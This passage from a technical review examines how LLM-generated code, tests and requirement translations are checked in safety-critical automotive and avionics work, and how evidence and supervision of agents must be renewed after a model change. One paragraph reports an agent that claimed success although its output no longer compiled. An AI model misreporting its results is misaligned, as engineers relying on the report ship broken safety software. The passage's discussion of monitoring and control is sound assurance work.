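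The main difficulty with this design is that its checks may not be independent. If models write the code, the tests and the reviews, all three may contain the same misreading of the requirement. Static analysis looks for other kinds of error, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cautions that coverage measured on faulty code does not necessarily show whether the tests will find the fault. In the earlier talk on contract-based design, Slotosch also has AI agents write software contracts, including assertions, so the few remaining human steps should include judging those assertions.

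*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how NVIDIA introduces AI more cautiously. At first, the AI only reviews software requirements and cannot edit them. Generators follow once the reviewers have proved reliable, and the reviewers then help catch the generators' mistakes. The team analyses possible errors in each of the tool's eight processing phases and prefers false alarms to missed defects. It expects the lowest tool confidence level, but rules out using the tool as the only evidence that requirements are adequate. The slides give no detection rates. Even if the reviewers performed well on human-written requirements, they might miss a generator's mistakes, since both may have the same blind spots.

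*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that starts from a revised requirements document. For each section of the new version, language models find the matching sections of the old one and list the changes. Further steps turn each change into a small update to the system's architecture in SysML v2 (a modelling language for engineering systems) and into tests tied to specific ports and states in that architecture. Conventional programs merge the language models' answers, compile each update and check for faults such as two outputs driving the same input.

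The paper gives accuracy figures only for matching sections, using two public versions of an automotive process standard. Three models together found 79 per cent of the relevant old sections, so all three missed about a fifth. A text-similarity check then raised precision, the share of proposed matches that were right, to 87 per cent but slightly lowered the number found. A missed section is dangerous because no later step in the chain detects the omission. If a revision shortened the braking delay from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds and the models missed it, the old code would still pass all the old tests.

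Cheng and colleagues illustrate the SysML v2 and testing stages with an emergency-braking example but do not score them. In the example, an agent reported success although its final output had a full stop in place of a double colon and no longer compiled. The toolchain now saves each version that passes the checks and restores the latest one after a failure. Parts of the toolchain are in industrial use, where the team reports substantial time savings but gives no figures.

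The event-chain workflow in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* works in the opposite direction, from code to a model of its behaviour. An LLM identifies the vehicle signals in a Python program and reconstructs the program as a sequence of events. A conventional program then checks ordering rules, for example that braking comes after the camera has detected a pedestrian. The test used three faulty programs: one accelerated towards the pedestrian, one relied on a laser sensor that the car didn't have, and one braked before any detection. In ten runs per program, GPT-5 produced a correct event chain 9, 9 and 10 times, and the smaller Llama 3.3 7, 8 and 8 times.

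Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The test also included no fault-free programs, so it cannot show how often the workflow raises false alarms. The more basic weakness is that the rule checker receives only the LLM's reconstruction. If the LLM puts the events in the expected order instead of the order in the code, the checker cannot detect the fault. The published rules also cover only the order of events, so they could not express the braking function's time window.

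### After a model update

*AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, and it recommends treating a change of model as a release in its own right. Providers may also change models without notice. In a small trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests such a change as the cause, although random variation in the model's output could also explain the failure.

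Avionics already has a way to decide how much evidence to renew. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), under DO-330 an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting needs no new qualification, an unchanged tool in a new setting needs evidence that the setting is equivalent, and a changed tool needs requalification to the extent an impact analysis requires. The main question is whether the change affects how the tool's output relates to the certification objectives. The models in the example chain are not qualified tools, but a team can ask the same question about them.

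If the provider replaces the model after the team has released the braking function, the proof, the signed formula and the test results remain valid because they concern particular files, regardless of what produced them. Evidence about how well people and tools catch the model's mistakes does not carry over in the same way, because the new model may make different mistakes.

| Pattern | What survives | What to redo before using new output |
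|---|---|---|
| LLM-in-the-loop | Accepted code, its proof and the checker's qualification | The limit on attempts, and the estimate of how many wrong drafts the checker accepts |
| Specification front-end | Signed formulas and the glossary | Fidelity tests, and the rate at which reviewers catch planted errors |
| Human-on-the-loop | Work that the team verified in full before release | Alert settings, access tests and the supervisors' detection rate |

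After a model change, work with LLM-in-the-loop can resume fairly soon because the checker still examines every new draft. A specification front-end needs more care. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases in which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, and recommends using fresh cases as well as a fixed set. This measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, but a solver can compare the content of formulas. If the new model retranslates 200 requirements and 16 formulas differ in meaning from the old model's, the measure is 8 per cent, and engineers have 16 distinguishing traces to judge. Some differences will be improvements, but *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer models also got some cases wrong that their predecessors had got right, particularly with prompts that prescribed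 rigid steps.

Under human-on-the-loop, the agent should stop until the team has repeated the supervision tests. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for automatic monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with a recorded baseline. A new model makes the baseline meaningless, so the team suspends the agent, records a new baseline and validates it before the agent resumes. Supervisors also compare the agent's behaviour with what they have seen before, and that experience takes longer to rebuild than a recorded baseline.

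An update can also weaken the part of the argument that depends on two models together. Suppose the vendor withdraws the test-writing model, and the team replaces it with one from the same family as the code-writing model. Both models may pass their own regression tests, but their mistakes may coincide more often than before. The team therefore has to repeat the planted-error trial on the two together and record which errors both miss.
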